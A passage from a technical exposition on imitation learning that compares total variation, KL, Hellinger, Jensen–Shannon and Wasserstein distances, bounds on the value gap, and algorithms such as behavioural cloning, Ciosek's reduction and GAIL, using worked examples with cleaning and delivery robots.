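The probability of any event is at most one percentage point higher under the learner than under the expert. This includes events nobody listed in advance, such as driving past the school, or turning back twice and then delivering late. Equivalently, the coupling can pair the expert's days with the learner's so that they are identical from start to finish on at least 99 days out of 100.

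A bound on the occupancy distance gives the same protection only for events at a single step. In the corridor, that distance is zero at both crates, but the probability of changing sides rises from 0 to 1/2.

The guarantee also depends on what a trajectory records. It covers an unrecorded event, such as frightening a child, if the event's probability depends only on the recorded states and actions, and does so in the same way for both robots. If the expert also sounds a horn near the school and the demonstrations omit the horn, a learner could match every recorded trajectory and still frighten more children than the expert does.

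### When the event is rare

A change of one percentage point is small for the rate of late deliveries but very large for the rate of serious accidents. Suppose the expert has a serious accident on one day in a million. A learner within a TV of 0.01 could have one on about one day in a hundred. In a fleet of 1,000 robots working daily, the expert's policy would cause about one accident every three years, while the learner's could cause about 3,650 a year. To guarantee that the learner has at most twice as many accidents as the expert, the TV would have to be at most one in a million.

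Cohen and colleagues argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should worry people much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. They point out that humans keep the probability of most truly devastating events below 1%, and that a demonstrator who almost never causes an event may have a very good reason. TV treats the two rises almost alike, because each is about one percentage point.

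The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) separates them, because it depends on the ratio of the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If P is the learner's distribution and Q is the expert's, the rise from one in a billion to 1% gives a KL of 0.15, and the rise from 1% to 2% gives 0.004, about 39 times less. The KL is infinite if the learner ever does something the expert never does. If the expert's distribution comes first instead, KL penalises a learner most for leaving out things the expert does. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training reduces this second version.

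Cohen and colleagues bound the KL with the imitator first, and then use it to limit the probability of rare events. Their imitator works in an environment that never restarts, and it can hand over any decision to the demonstrator. It holds a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and updates their weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models ranked no lower.
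2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
3. It picks an action with these probabilities, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models remain, and their predictions for where the robot begins its evening are the two distributions from the start of this section. The lower of the two probabilities is 0.3 for the kitchen, 0.3 for the hall and 0.2 for the dock. These add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks for help with probability 0.2, which is the TV between the two models. As evidence accumulates, the remaining models come to agree and the imitator asks for help less often.

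Let p be the probability that the demonstrator would cause a bad event B within t steps, w the prior weight of the true demonstrator model, |A| the number of actions, and E the event that the true model always stays among those kept. The main theorem states that

$$\Pr[B\cap E]\le\frac{t^2s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3},\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

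The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the bound after a single step falls below 1 only when p is smaller than about one in 10³⁴⁵⁶. The probability that the true model drops out, which can be as high as α/w (1% here), must be added to this bound. The theorem therefore shows that such an imitator can exist in principle, but it gives no usable figure for the risk of an accident.

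The imitator did much better in a toy example. It stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it chose among about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The list of models has to include the true demonstrator, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often infeasible for a real demonstrator. The designer has to set α well below the prior weight of the true model without knowing which model is true. The environment and the demonstrator must react to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. The demonstrator also has to remain available indefinitely, though they are needed less and less often.

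### Pinsker's inequality and the Hellinger distance

A small KL implies a small TV, by Pinsker's inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

For the cleaning robots' first minute, the KL with the expert first is 0.088, so the TV is at most 0.21, close to its true value of 0.2. A small TV does not guarantee a small KL. If once in a million episodes a learner does something the expert never does, the KL with the learner first is infinite, even though the TV is tiny.

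KL is also convenient for long episodes. When two Markovian policies act in the same environment, the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of their trajectory probabilities. The KL between their trajectory distributions is then the sum over steps of the average KL between their actions in the states that the first policy visits. We can therefore bound the trajectory TV by applying Pinsker's inequality once to this sum.

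The Hellinger distance H is symmetric and never infinite:

$$H^2(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2,\qquad H^2\le\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt2\,H$$

In the example, H² is 0.021 and H is 0.146, so TV must lie between 0.021 and 0.207. A small Hellinger distance therefore means a small TV, and vice versa. Theorists often work with H² because maximum-likelihood training controls it directly.

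Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, point out that H² gives a much tighter bound on TV when the expert is deterministic. The trajectory TV is then at most a constant times H², and the constant is 2 with the definition above. For example, suppose the environment has no randomness and the learner follows the expert throughout with probability q. The TV is 1 − q, which equals (1 − √q)(1 + √q), and H² is 1 − √q. Since 1 + √q is at most 2, the TV is at most twice H². If H² is 0.0001, the TV is at most 0.0002 for a deterministic expert but could be as high as 0.014 for a randomising one.

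The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Adversarial imitation methods use it because a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's can estimate it. But Zhu and colleagues warn that the classifier may give almost no guidance early in training, when the learner visits states that the expert never does. If the two distributions don't overlap, the divergence is at its maximum however far apart they are, so a small improvement in the learner doesn't change it.

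### Actions that differ by a hair

Lack of overlap is a much more common problem when actions are continuous. Suppose the expert always steers 10 degrees left at a bend, and the learner always steers 10.001 degrees left. The TV is 1, because the two never take exactly the same action. The squared Hellinger distance is also 1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 and the KL is infinite. None of these values would change if the learner steered into a wall instead.

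More demonstrations don't solve this. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider an expert whose action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than that number does. From n exact examples at random points, the learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action on average. But between two examples the expert's action could take infinitely many values, so in the worst case the learner has zero probability of choosing exactly the right one. With 1,000 demonstrations, the typical error is about a thousandth, but the worst-case TV at a new point is still 1.

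Results that rely on learning the expert's policy in TV or Hellinger distance, including those of Foster and colleagues, therefore don't apply to deterministic experts with continuous actions. The theorems remain true, but their starting condition can't be met in this setting. They still apply to language models, whose actions are tokens from a finite list.

Randomness in the actions can restore the overlap. If the expert's and learner's angles both vary around their intended values with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, a difference of 0.001 degrees between the intended values gives a TV of only 0.004. Block and colleagues similarly add noise, but to the observations that a policy acts on. If the policy acts on one observation at a time, Pinsker's inequality shows that for two observations a distance u apart and noise with standard deviation σ, the TV between the resulting actions is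 at most u/(2σ). A small drift off course then causes only a small change in the action probabilities.

Rounding is another option. Cao and Xie study policies that choose from a finite set of representative actions, as many robot models built on language-model architectures do. If the representative angles are whole degrees, 10 and 10.001 both round to 10, and the TV falls to 0. But 10.499 and 10.501 round to different angles, so their TV is still 1. More demonstrations also don't remove the difference between the true and rounded actions, which may grow over a long episode.

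### Closeness up to a tolerance

The coupling definition suggests a more direct solution, which is to count two actions as different only if they are more than ε apart. Block and colleagues do this with

$$\Delta_{\varepsilon}(P,Q)=\min_{\text{couplings}}\Pr\big[\|X-Y\|>\varepsilon\big]$$

With ε = 0, this is the ordinary TV. Suppose an expert steers 30 degrees left or 30 degrees right round an obstacle, with equal probability. A learner steers 29.9 degrees left with probability 0.6 and 29.9 degrees right with probability 0.4. The TV between the two is 1. With a tolerance of half a degree, the distance is 0.1, which reflects the learner's bias towards the left but not its error of a tenth of a degree in steering angle.

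Block and colleagues apply the same idea to behaviour over time. For each time step, they take the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the expert's and the learner's states or actions differ by more than ε, and they report the largest of these probabilities. They explain that imitation would be easy to analyse if a learner could reach ε = 0, but real experts' actions usually lie on thin surfaces within the space of possible actions, so the overlap problem returns. Because their measure is computed one step at a time, it would not detect the changes of side in the corridor. To control the distance between whole trajectories, they need a further assumption, such as that the expert's memory is short.

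A tolerance also weakens the guarantee for events. If the distance is 0.01 with a tolerance of one centimetre, the learner's probability of hitting a wall is at most the expert's probability of hitting the wall or coming within a centimetre of it, plus 0.01. This bound is nearly as good as the original guarantee if the expert keeps half a metre from the wall, but almost useless if the expert regularly passes half a centimetre from it. Whoever sets the tolerance therefore has to know which small differences are harmless, a judgement that ordinary TV doesn't require.

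The Wasserstein distance avoids a sharp cut-off by averaging how far apart the two actions are:

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\text{couplings}}\mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|$$

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. If the expert steers at 10 degrees and the learner at 10.001, it is 0.001 degrees. If the learner steers at 90 degrees, it is 80 degrees, so unlike total variation distance, it distinguishes a slight error from a crash. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for distributions that barely overlap, but someone has to choose how to measure distance. For a robot moving through a building, straight-line distance would treat two rooms that share a wall as close even if the door is at the far end of the corridor, whereas the length of the shortest path would treat them as far apart.

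A small Wasserstein distance implies closeness up to a tolerance, because Δ_ε is never more than W/ε. This bound can be very loose. In the obstacle example, the learner's bias moves a tenth of the probability by almost 60 degrees, and W is about 6.1 degrees. With a tolerance of half a degree, the bound is about 12, although Δ_ε is only 0.1 and no probability can exceed 1. Because the Wasserstein distance is an average, it can also hide rare failures. A robot that is always one centimetre off the expert's path has the same Wasserstein distance as one that follows the path exactly on 999 days and ends up ten metres away on the thousandth.

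## What each measure implies about the other

The total variation distance between a learner's behaviour and the expert's limits how much return the learner could be losing. A small value gap usually doesn't show that their behaviour is similar, because two learners can behave very differently and earn the same return. It does show this when the gap is small under every possible reward or, if the expert is deterministic, under one specially chosen reward.

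### From similar behaviour to similar return

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let 𝓡 be a class of such rewards that includes the true one, r. Then

$$\Delta_r(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{r'\in\mathcal R}\Delta_{r'}(\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{TV}\big(d_h^{\pi_E},d_h^{\pi}\big)\;\le\;H\cdot\mathrm{TV}\big(P^{\pi_E},P^{\pi}\big)$$

The gap under the true reward can't exceed the largest gap in a class that contains it. To see why occupancy measures limit the worst-case gap, take any reward in the class and any step h:

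$$\sum_{s,a}\big(d_h^{\pi_E}-d_h^{\pi}\big)\,r_h\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}\big(d_h^{\pi_E}-d_h^{\pi}\big)_+\,r_h\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}\big(d_h^{\pi_E}-d_h^{\pi}\big)_+=\mathrm{TV}\big(d_h^{\pi_E},d_h^{\pi}\big)$$

The plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. The difference is negative for state-action pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert, and any reward there would only narrow the gap. Replacing the remaining rewards with 1, their maximum, can only widen it. The resulting sum is the TV at step h, and adding up the steps gives the bound. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) uses the same argument to bound how much value is lost when the learner makes one decision before the expert takes over again.

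The last inequality in the chain holds because the TV at a single step can't exceed the trajectory TV. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves more generally that applying the same function to the outcomes of two distributions never increases the TV between them. Here the function picks out one step of the trajectory. *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) uses a version for random functions. For example, filming both robots with the same noisy camera can't make them easier to tell apart.

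If the class contains every reward between 0 and 1, the worst-case gap equals the sum of the occupancy distances:

$$\max_{r_h(s,a)\in[0,1]}\Delta_r(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{TV}\big(d_h^{\pi_E},d_h^{\pi}\big)$$

The reward that reaches this maximum is 1 for every state-action pair that the expert visits more often than the learner, and 0 for all others. With this reward, both inequalities in the proof become equalities.

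A delivery robot turns left at the depot on 80% of mornings and, on 10% of its arrivals, drives past the customer's door without handing over the parcel. The expert always turns left and always hands over the parcel.

| Step | State and action | Expert | Learner | Difference | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot, turn left | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | Depot, turn right | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
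| 2 | Left street, drive on | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | Right street, drive on | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | Customer, hand over | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 3 | Customer, drive on | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | Left street, drive on | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 3 | Right street, drive on | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |

The positive differences add up to 0.2 at step 1, 0.2 at step 2 and 0.11 at step 3, so the worst-case gap over all rewards is 0.51. Under the reward in the last column, the expert earns 3 and the learner 2.49.

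Under the true reward, which is given only for deliveries, the value gap is 0.09. Suppose the company isn't sure what the reward is, and thinks it might be given for deliveries, for using the left street at step 2, or for a weighted average of the two. The largest gap in this small class is 0.2, which occurs when the reward is given only for using the left street.

The learner drives left and delivers with probability 0.648, compared with 0.9 for the expert, and gets stuck on the left street with probability 0.08, compared with 0.1 for the expert. The trajectory TV is therefore (0.9 − 0.648) + (0.1 − 0.08) = 0.272, and three times that is about 0.82. The four quantities in the chain are 0.09, 0.2, 0.51 and 0.82.

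In some tasks all four are equal. Swamy and colleagues use an example called Cliff, in which one mistake leaves the learner stuck for the rest of the episode. Suppose the learner falls off the cliff at the first of 1,000 steps with probability 0.01, and every step on the safe path earns 1. The trajectory TV is 0.01, but the learner loses an average of 10, which is H times the TV. Any general bound on the value gap in terms of trajectory TV therefore needs the factor H.

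The same chain also holds for the absolute value of the gap, so a learner can outperform the expert only by behaving differently, and the size of that difference limits the improvement. The cleaning robot that spends five minutes in each room beats its expert by 1 over a ten-minute evening, so its occupancy distances must add up to at least 1 and its trajectory TV must be at least 0.1.

### What the bound takes for granted

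The bound requires a limit on how much reward is at stake. Suppose a robot's worst possible day costs its owner 10,000 dollars more than an ordinary day. A trajectory TV of 0.01 then allows an expected loss of 100 dollars a day, even if the expert never has an accident. To guarantee an expected loss below 1 dollar a day, the TV must be below 0.0001. If the possible damage has no limit, even a very small TV above zero doesn't bound the average loss.

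The bound also doubles if rewards run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, prove a bound for discounted tasks with this factor of 2:

$$|V^{\pi}-V^{\pi_E}|\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\rho_{\pi},\rho_{\pi_E})$$

Here V is the discounted value, ρ is the discounted occupancy measure, R_max bounds the absolute value of the reward, and 1/(1−γ) replaces H. Ciosek's bound has the same factor of 2 for rewards between 0 and 1, where it is unnecessary. The proof sums the absolute differences between the distributions, so it counts each piece of misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess.

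When the total return can't exceed R, the gap is also at most R times the trajectory TV. Foster and colleagues call this version of their result trivial, but it can be much tighter than the bound with H. A delivery earns at most 1 a day, so the trajectory TV of 0.272 limits the learner's loss to 0.272, while the bound with H gives 0.82. For a language model that solves a mathematics problem in thousands of steps and receives a single mark, the bound doesn't depend on the number of steps.

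The reward must also depend only on the states and actions being compared. If it depends on something the demonstrations omit, such as the horn near the school, a learner can match every recorded occupancy and still earn less reward than the expert. The problem is harder when the expert acts on something that the learner can't see and that affects the reward. The reward can still depend on the next state, because both robots face the same transition probabilities and we can replace such a reward with its average for each state and action.

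Occupancy measures determine the expected return only if the return is a sum of per-step rewards. In the earlier example of two crates in a corridor, the expert always passes both on the same side, while the learner chooses a side separately for each. If the return is 1 for passing both crates on the same side and 0 otherwise, the expert's return is 1 and the learner's averages 0.5, even though their occupancy measures are identical. The trajectory TV of 0.5 still correctly bounds the value gap, because the bound applies to any return that depends on the recorded trajectory.

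Trajectory TV also limits differences in features of the return other than its average. The return is a function of the trajectory, so if trajectory TV is 0.01, the learner's and expert's probabilities of earning less than any given amount differ by at most 0.01. A common measure of risk is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this average differs by at most ε/α when the Wasserstein distance between two return distributions is ε. For a cleaning robot that earns between 0 and 10 each evening, a trajectory TV of 0.01 gives a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.1. Over their worst 5% of evenings, the learner could therefore average up to 2 less than the expert.

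### From similar return to similar behaviour

The always-left and always-right delivery robots have a value gap of 0 and a trajectory TV of 1. The value gap compares policies only by their values, and many policies can have the same value. For example, every policy has value 0 if the reward is 0 everywhere.

A small value gap under every reward is much more informative than a small gap under one. To compare the probabilities that the expert and learner visit a set of state-action pairs at a given step, choose a reward that is 1 for those pairs at that step and 0 otherwise. The value gap is then the difference between the two probabilities. Ciosek uses this argument to prove that if the gap in average reward is at most ε for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, then the TV is also at most ε.

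If both policies are Markovian, we can go on from occupancies to whole trajectories. Let the expert control the entire episode at first, then replace its policy with the learner's one step at a time, starting from the last. Each replacement changes the trajectory distribution by at most the average TV between the two policies' actions at that step, in the states the expert visits. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* uses the same kind of step-by-step replacement. The average TV between actions is in turn at most twice the occupancy distance at that step, so

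$$\mathrm{TV}(P^{\pi_E},P^{\pi})\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi_E}}\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{E,h}(\cdot|s),\pi_h(\cdot|s)\big)\le2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{TV}\big(d_h^{\pi_E},d_h^{\pi}\big)$$

For Markovian policies, a worst-case gap of 0.01 therefore guarantees a trajectory TV of at most 0.02. In the corridor, where the expert has memory, the worst-case gap over rewards for single steps is 0, but the trajectory TV is 0.5.

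### A reward for agreeing with the expert

When the expert is deterministic, one reward is enough. Let it pay 1 whenever the learner's action is the one the expert would have taken in that state, and 0 otherwise. The expert earns H in every episode, and the learner loses 1 each time it deviates. The value gap is therefore the expected number of deviations per episode, and

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^{\pi_E},P^{\pi})=\Pr_{\pi}[\text{at least one deviation}]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{number of deviations}]=\Delta_{\text{agree}}(\pi)$$

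The equality on the left holds because the expert never deviates from itself and the learner behaves exactly like the expert until its first deviation. The inequality holds because the number of deviations is at least one in any episode where the learner deviates.

The learner in the table turns right on 20% of mornings and drives past the door on 9%. It deviates 0.29 times a day on average, so its value gap under the agreement reward is 0.29. It deviates twice on 1.8% of days, so it deviates at least once on 27.2% of days. This equals the trajectory TV of 0.272 that we found earlier by comparing the trajectories directly.

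Defining this reward in every state requires knowing what the expert would do even in states it never visits. But the bound on TV still holds if the reward in those unvisited states takes any values from 0 to 1, because the first deviation always happens in a state that the expert visits. What the learner does after that doesn't affect whether the episode contains a deviation.

Foster and colleagues extend the idea to any two policies. One policy acts, and in each state it visits, the other independently draws an action. They define ρ as the probability that the two actions differ at least once, and prove that the value gap is at most R times ρ and that ρ is the same whichever policy acts. This symmetry holds because the probability of complete agreement includes both policies' action probabilities at every step, so swapping the policies doesn't change it. We can therefore use the expert's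 demonstrations to estimate the probability that the learner will deviate from the expert at least once when the learner is in control.

If the expert is deterministic, ρ equals the trajectory TV and is within constant factors of the squared Hellinger distance, which Foster and colleagues use to derive guarantees for behavioural cloning. If the expert randomises, ρ can be large even for a perfect imitator. For example, two copies of the robot that turns left 70% of the time and right 30% would disagree on 42% of days, although the TV between them is zero.

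### Ciosek's reduction to reinforcement learning

In practice the learner has only the expert's demonstrations, not its full policy. Ciosek therefore gives a reward of 1 to every state-action pair that appears in the demonstrations and 0 to every other pair, then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward. Wang and colleagues had proposed the same reward in 2019 without a guarantee. Ciosek showed that, for a deterministic expert, the resulting policy is close to the expert's in both value and TV.

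The proof assumes a finite number of states and a task that runs forever, and it compares how often each policy visits each state-action pair in the long run. Each policy's distribution over states must converge to a long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the starting state. The expert's mixing time τ is the number of steps after which, from any starting state, the TV between the expert's current and long-run distributions over states is at most 1/4.

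1. With enough data, the pairs missing from the demonstrations account for only a small fraction κ of the expert's time. The expert therefore earns at least 1 − κ per step under the artificial reward, and the best policy for that reward earns at least as much.
2. A learner that earns 1 − κ per step takes the expert's action on at least that fraction of steps. Each time it returns to the expert's actions after a deviation, it may need a while to get back to the expert's usual states. Ciosek shows that this delay costs at most about 4τκ per step, whatever the true reward is.
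3. The learner's loss is therefore at most κ(1 + 4τ) per step under every reward between 0 and 1. Since this covers every reward, the TV has the same limit.

With a mixing time of 10 steps, missing 0.1% of the expert's behaviour leads to a TV of at most 0.041. The proof uses agreement with the expert to bound the value gap, then uses the value gap to bound the TV. The second step requires the worst-case value gap, because a small gap under the true reward alone isn't enough to bound the TV.

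To guarantee a TV of at most η with probability 1 − δ, Ciosek requires this many recorded steps of the expert's behaviour:

$$N\ge\max\Big\{800\,|S|,\;450\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big\}\,\frac{\tau_{\text{mix}}^3}{\eta^2}$$

For 100 states, a mixing time of 10, a TV of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives eight billion steps. This is a worst-case figure, and Ciosek's experiments on four simulated walking and running robots needed far fewer. With 16 episodes of demonstrations, the method did about as well as more complicated ones. But these robots have continuous states and actions, so no exact state-action pair ever recurs. Ciosek therefore used a reward that falls as the distance to the nearest demonstrated pair grows, and the theorem does not apply to that version.

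The theorem also concerns the average reward per step, whereas many reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (2023), which proves its own bound on the TV between expert and imitator, includes a lemma showing that a policy close to optimal for the discounted sum is also close to optimal on average, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

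The reduction fails if the expert randomises. Demonstrations from the robot that turns left on 70% of mornings contain both turns, so both earn a reward of 1. A robot that always turns left therefore gets the maximum reward, but its TV from the expert is 0.3. Ciosek points out that no other fixed reward would solve this, because every fixed reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

### Classes of reward between one and all

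Between a single known reward and every possible reward, there are many intermediate classes. Each defines its own measure of the difference between two distributions, called an integral probability metric. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, give the general form, where 𝓕 is the chosen class of functions:

$$\gamma_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f\big|$$

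If P and Q are the expert's and learner's occupancy measures at one step, and the functions are rewards, this is the worst-case gap at that step.

| Rewards in the class | Resulting measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | Absolute value gap | Anything that reward doesn't score |
| Weighted sums of given features, weight vector of length at most 1 | Distance between feature expectations | Differences that leave the average features unchanged |
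| Rewards that change no faster than the state and action do (1-Lipschitz) | Wasserstein distance | Small differences that matter a lot |
| Functions that a neural network of a given size can compute | Neural distance | Patterns the network can't represent |
| All rewards between 0 and 1 | Total variation distance | Nothing in the distributions compared |

*A Class of Dimension-free Metrics for the Convergence of Empirical Measures* (2021) defines TV with an even smaller class, containing only functions that are 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere. This gives the same value, because the worst-case reward always has this form. Sriperumbudur and colleagues allow functions between −1 and 1, so their TV is twice as large.

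Matching the expert's average on a larger class of functions gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to do. Swamy and colleagues point out that a learner that matches this average on every function in the class must earn the same return as the expert, as long as the true reward belongs to the class. The guarantee doesn't cover rewards outside the class.

The value gap can be zero for a whole class of rewards even when two policies behave very differently. In the cleaning robot example, the expert cleans the kitchen for four minutes, waits for two and cleans the hall for four. Abbeel and Ng's mixture spends the whole evening in the kitchen with probability 0.4, in the hall with probability 0.4 or on the dock with probability 0.2. The value gap between them is zero for every reward that is a weighted sum of the two features.

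Now suppose that only cleaning the kitchen in the first four minutes earns a reward, because the family then sits down to eat. The expert earns 4 and the mixture 1.6, a gap of 2.4. The largest gap for any reward between 0 and 1 per minute is 6.4 out of a possible 10. This is the sum of the total variation distances for each minute, which are 0.6 in each of the eight minutes when the expert cleans and 0.8 in each of the two when it waits.

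Lipschitz rewards leave out a different kind of difference, one caused by a sudden change in reward. If the expert steers at 10 degrees and the learner at 10.001, a reward that changes by at most 1 per degree can't differ by more than 0.001 between them. But if the wheel hits the kerb at any angle above 10.0005 degrees, the reward drops suddenly and isn't in the class. The TV distance of 1 allows for such a drop, while the Wasserstein distance of 0.001 bounds the difference in reward only if there is no drop. For most bends it's reasonable to assume there is none, and this assumption makes imitation possible with continuous actions.

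Sriperumbudur and colleagues also proved that TV is the only non-trivial measure that belongs both to this family and to the φ-divergences, which include KL and the squared Hellinger distance. The trivial exception is 0 for identical distributions and infinite for all others. A learner that minimises KL is therefore not minimising the worst-case gap over any class of rewards, and a guarantee about its return requires a further step such as Pinsker's inequality.

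*On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) frames imitation under an unknown reward as minimising the sum of absolute differences between the occupancy measures, which is twice the TV. It uses this formulation in its analysis, but reports that no practical method was known to minimise this sum. Many adversarial methods instead minimise a φ-divergence, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Ciosek notes that the TV is at most twice the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so reducing that divergence to 0.0025 would bring the TV to 0.1 or less.

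### How much to guard against

The case for TV is that nobody knows the true reward. Any narrower class of rewards leaves some out, and if the true reward is one of those, the learner can fail even when its value gap over the class is small. Lazzati and Metelli describe requiring the learner to do well under every possible reward as the usual way of handling this uncertainty. By the identity above, that means keeping the occupancy TV small, so the designer doesn't have to think of cases like the school or the family dinner beforehand.

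The main objection is that most of these rewards are absurd. The worst-case reward in the delivery example gives the robot credit for still being stuck on the left street at the end of the day. No customer wants that, but a learner judged by TV still has to match the expert on that reward, which takes data.

Suppose the expert parks in one of 100 bays, each with equal probability, and the learner copies the frequencies in its demonstrations. After 100 demonstrations, about 37 bays have never appeared. With a reward of 1 for parking in one of those bays and 0 otherwise, the expert averages about 0.37 and the learner gets 0. The TV is also 0.37 on average. For any single reward between 0 and 1 fixed before the demonstrations, the typical gap is at most 0.05. After 1,000 demonstrations, the average TV is still 0.12, while the typical gap for a reward fixed beforehand is at most 0.016.

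The worst-case reward here assigns high values to whatever the sample happened to miss. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, make a similar point about methods that match the expert's averages. Exact matching gives the expert's value when data is unlimited, but with a limited number of demonstrations, random variation in the sample can leave a value gap.

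Achieving a small TV can require far more demonstrations when the expert has memory. Lazzati and Metelli construct tasks with S states and H steps in which even (S−1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations leave an average TV of at least 0.18 between the expert's and the learner's return distributions. With 11 states and 7 steps, that is 999,999 demonstrations. This holds for every algorithm, including those given the reward and the transition probabilities. The trajectory TV must be at least as large, because the return is a function of the trajectory. Lazzati and Metelli therefore match return distributions in Wasserstein distance, which treats a return of 5.01 as close to 5.

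But guarding against absurd rewards often takes little data when the expert is deterministic and has a limited number of actions. Suppose a dispatcher assigns the bay at random each day, and the expert always enters a given bay from the same side. The learner doesn't have to estimate any frequencies, because the dispatcher produces them for both robots. It only has to see each bay once. After 1,000 demonstrations, the probability that tomorrow's bay has never appeared is about 0.00004, and the average TV is no larger than that. The designer then has little reason to settle for a narrower class of rewards. When the expert randomises or the actions are continuous, a narrower class can require much less data, but someone has to judge whether the rewards it leaves out are absurd.

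## What imitation algorithms minimise and how their errors grow

Imitation algorithms can't minimise the value gap directly because the reward is hidden, and few try to minimise total variation distance because it is hard to estimate from samples. Most minimise a substitute. The substitutes differ in how they measure the difference between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, and in whose states they measure it, the learner's or the expert's.

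Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, explains the choice of states using the example of a car learning to drive round a track. Behavioural cloning compares the learner's steering with the expert's in the states the expert recorded. GAIL, an adversarial method, lets the learner drive and compares its laps with the expert's. DAgger also lets the learner drive, but asks the expert what they would have done at each point and compares the learner's actions with those answers. If the learner drifts towards the kerb on a bend where the expert never does, cloning has no data for that position, GAIL penalises the car for being there, and DAgger records how the expert would steer back.

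### Cloning the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning minimises the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, with the expert first, in the expert's states:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi_E}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{E,h}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Nobody knows the expert's exact probabilities, so in practice the algorithm maximises the average log-probability of the recorded actions, which has the same solution when data is unlimited. If the delivery robot turned left on 14 of 20 recorded mornings, the fitted probability of turning left is 0.7.

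For Markovian policies, this sum of per-step KLs equals the KL between the trajectory distributions, so cloning limits the error over whole trajectories even though it only compares actions. If the sum is 0.02, the trajectory TV is at most 0.1 by Pinsker's inequality. But over 100 steps, a sum that small requires an average KL of 0.0002 per step.

### From inferred rewards to matched occupancies

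Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, looks for a reward under which the expert outperforms every other policy, but gives the other policies a bonus for randomness. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state the problem in terms of costs. With rewards instead, it is

$$\max_{r}\Big\{J_r(\pi_E)-\max_{\pi}\big[J_r(\pi)+\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)\big]\Big\}$$

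Ent(π) is the causal entropy, the expected sum of −log π(a|s) over the steps. It is highest when the policy chooses every action with equal probability.

Suppose the robot turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, and a left turn is worth w more than a right turn. The quantity to maximise is 0.7w − log(eʷ + 1). Its maximum is −0.61, at w = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The zero reward scores −0.69, so it no longer counts as an explanation of the expert's behaviour. With the bonus, the best policy under the maximising reward turns left with probability 0.7, as the expert does.

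Ho and Ermon proved a general version of this result. If any function of states and actions can serve as the reward, then reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, with the bonus, produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Consider the problem of finding the most random policy that visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does.
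2. Give each pair a price, positive or negative, that penalises the learner for visiting it too often or too rarely. These prices are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints.
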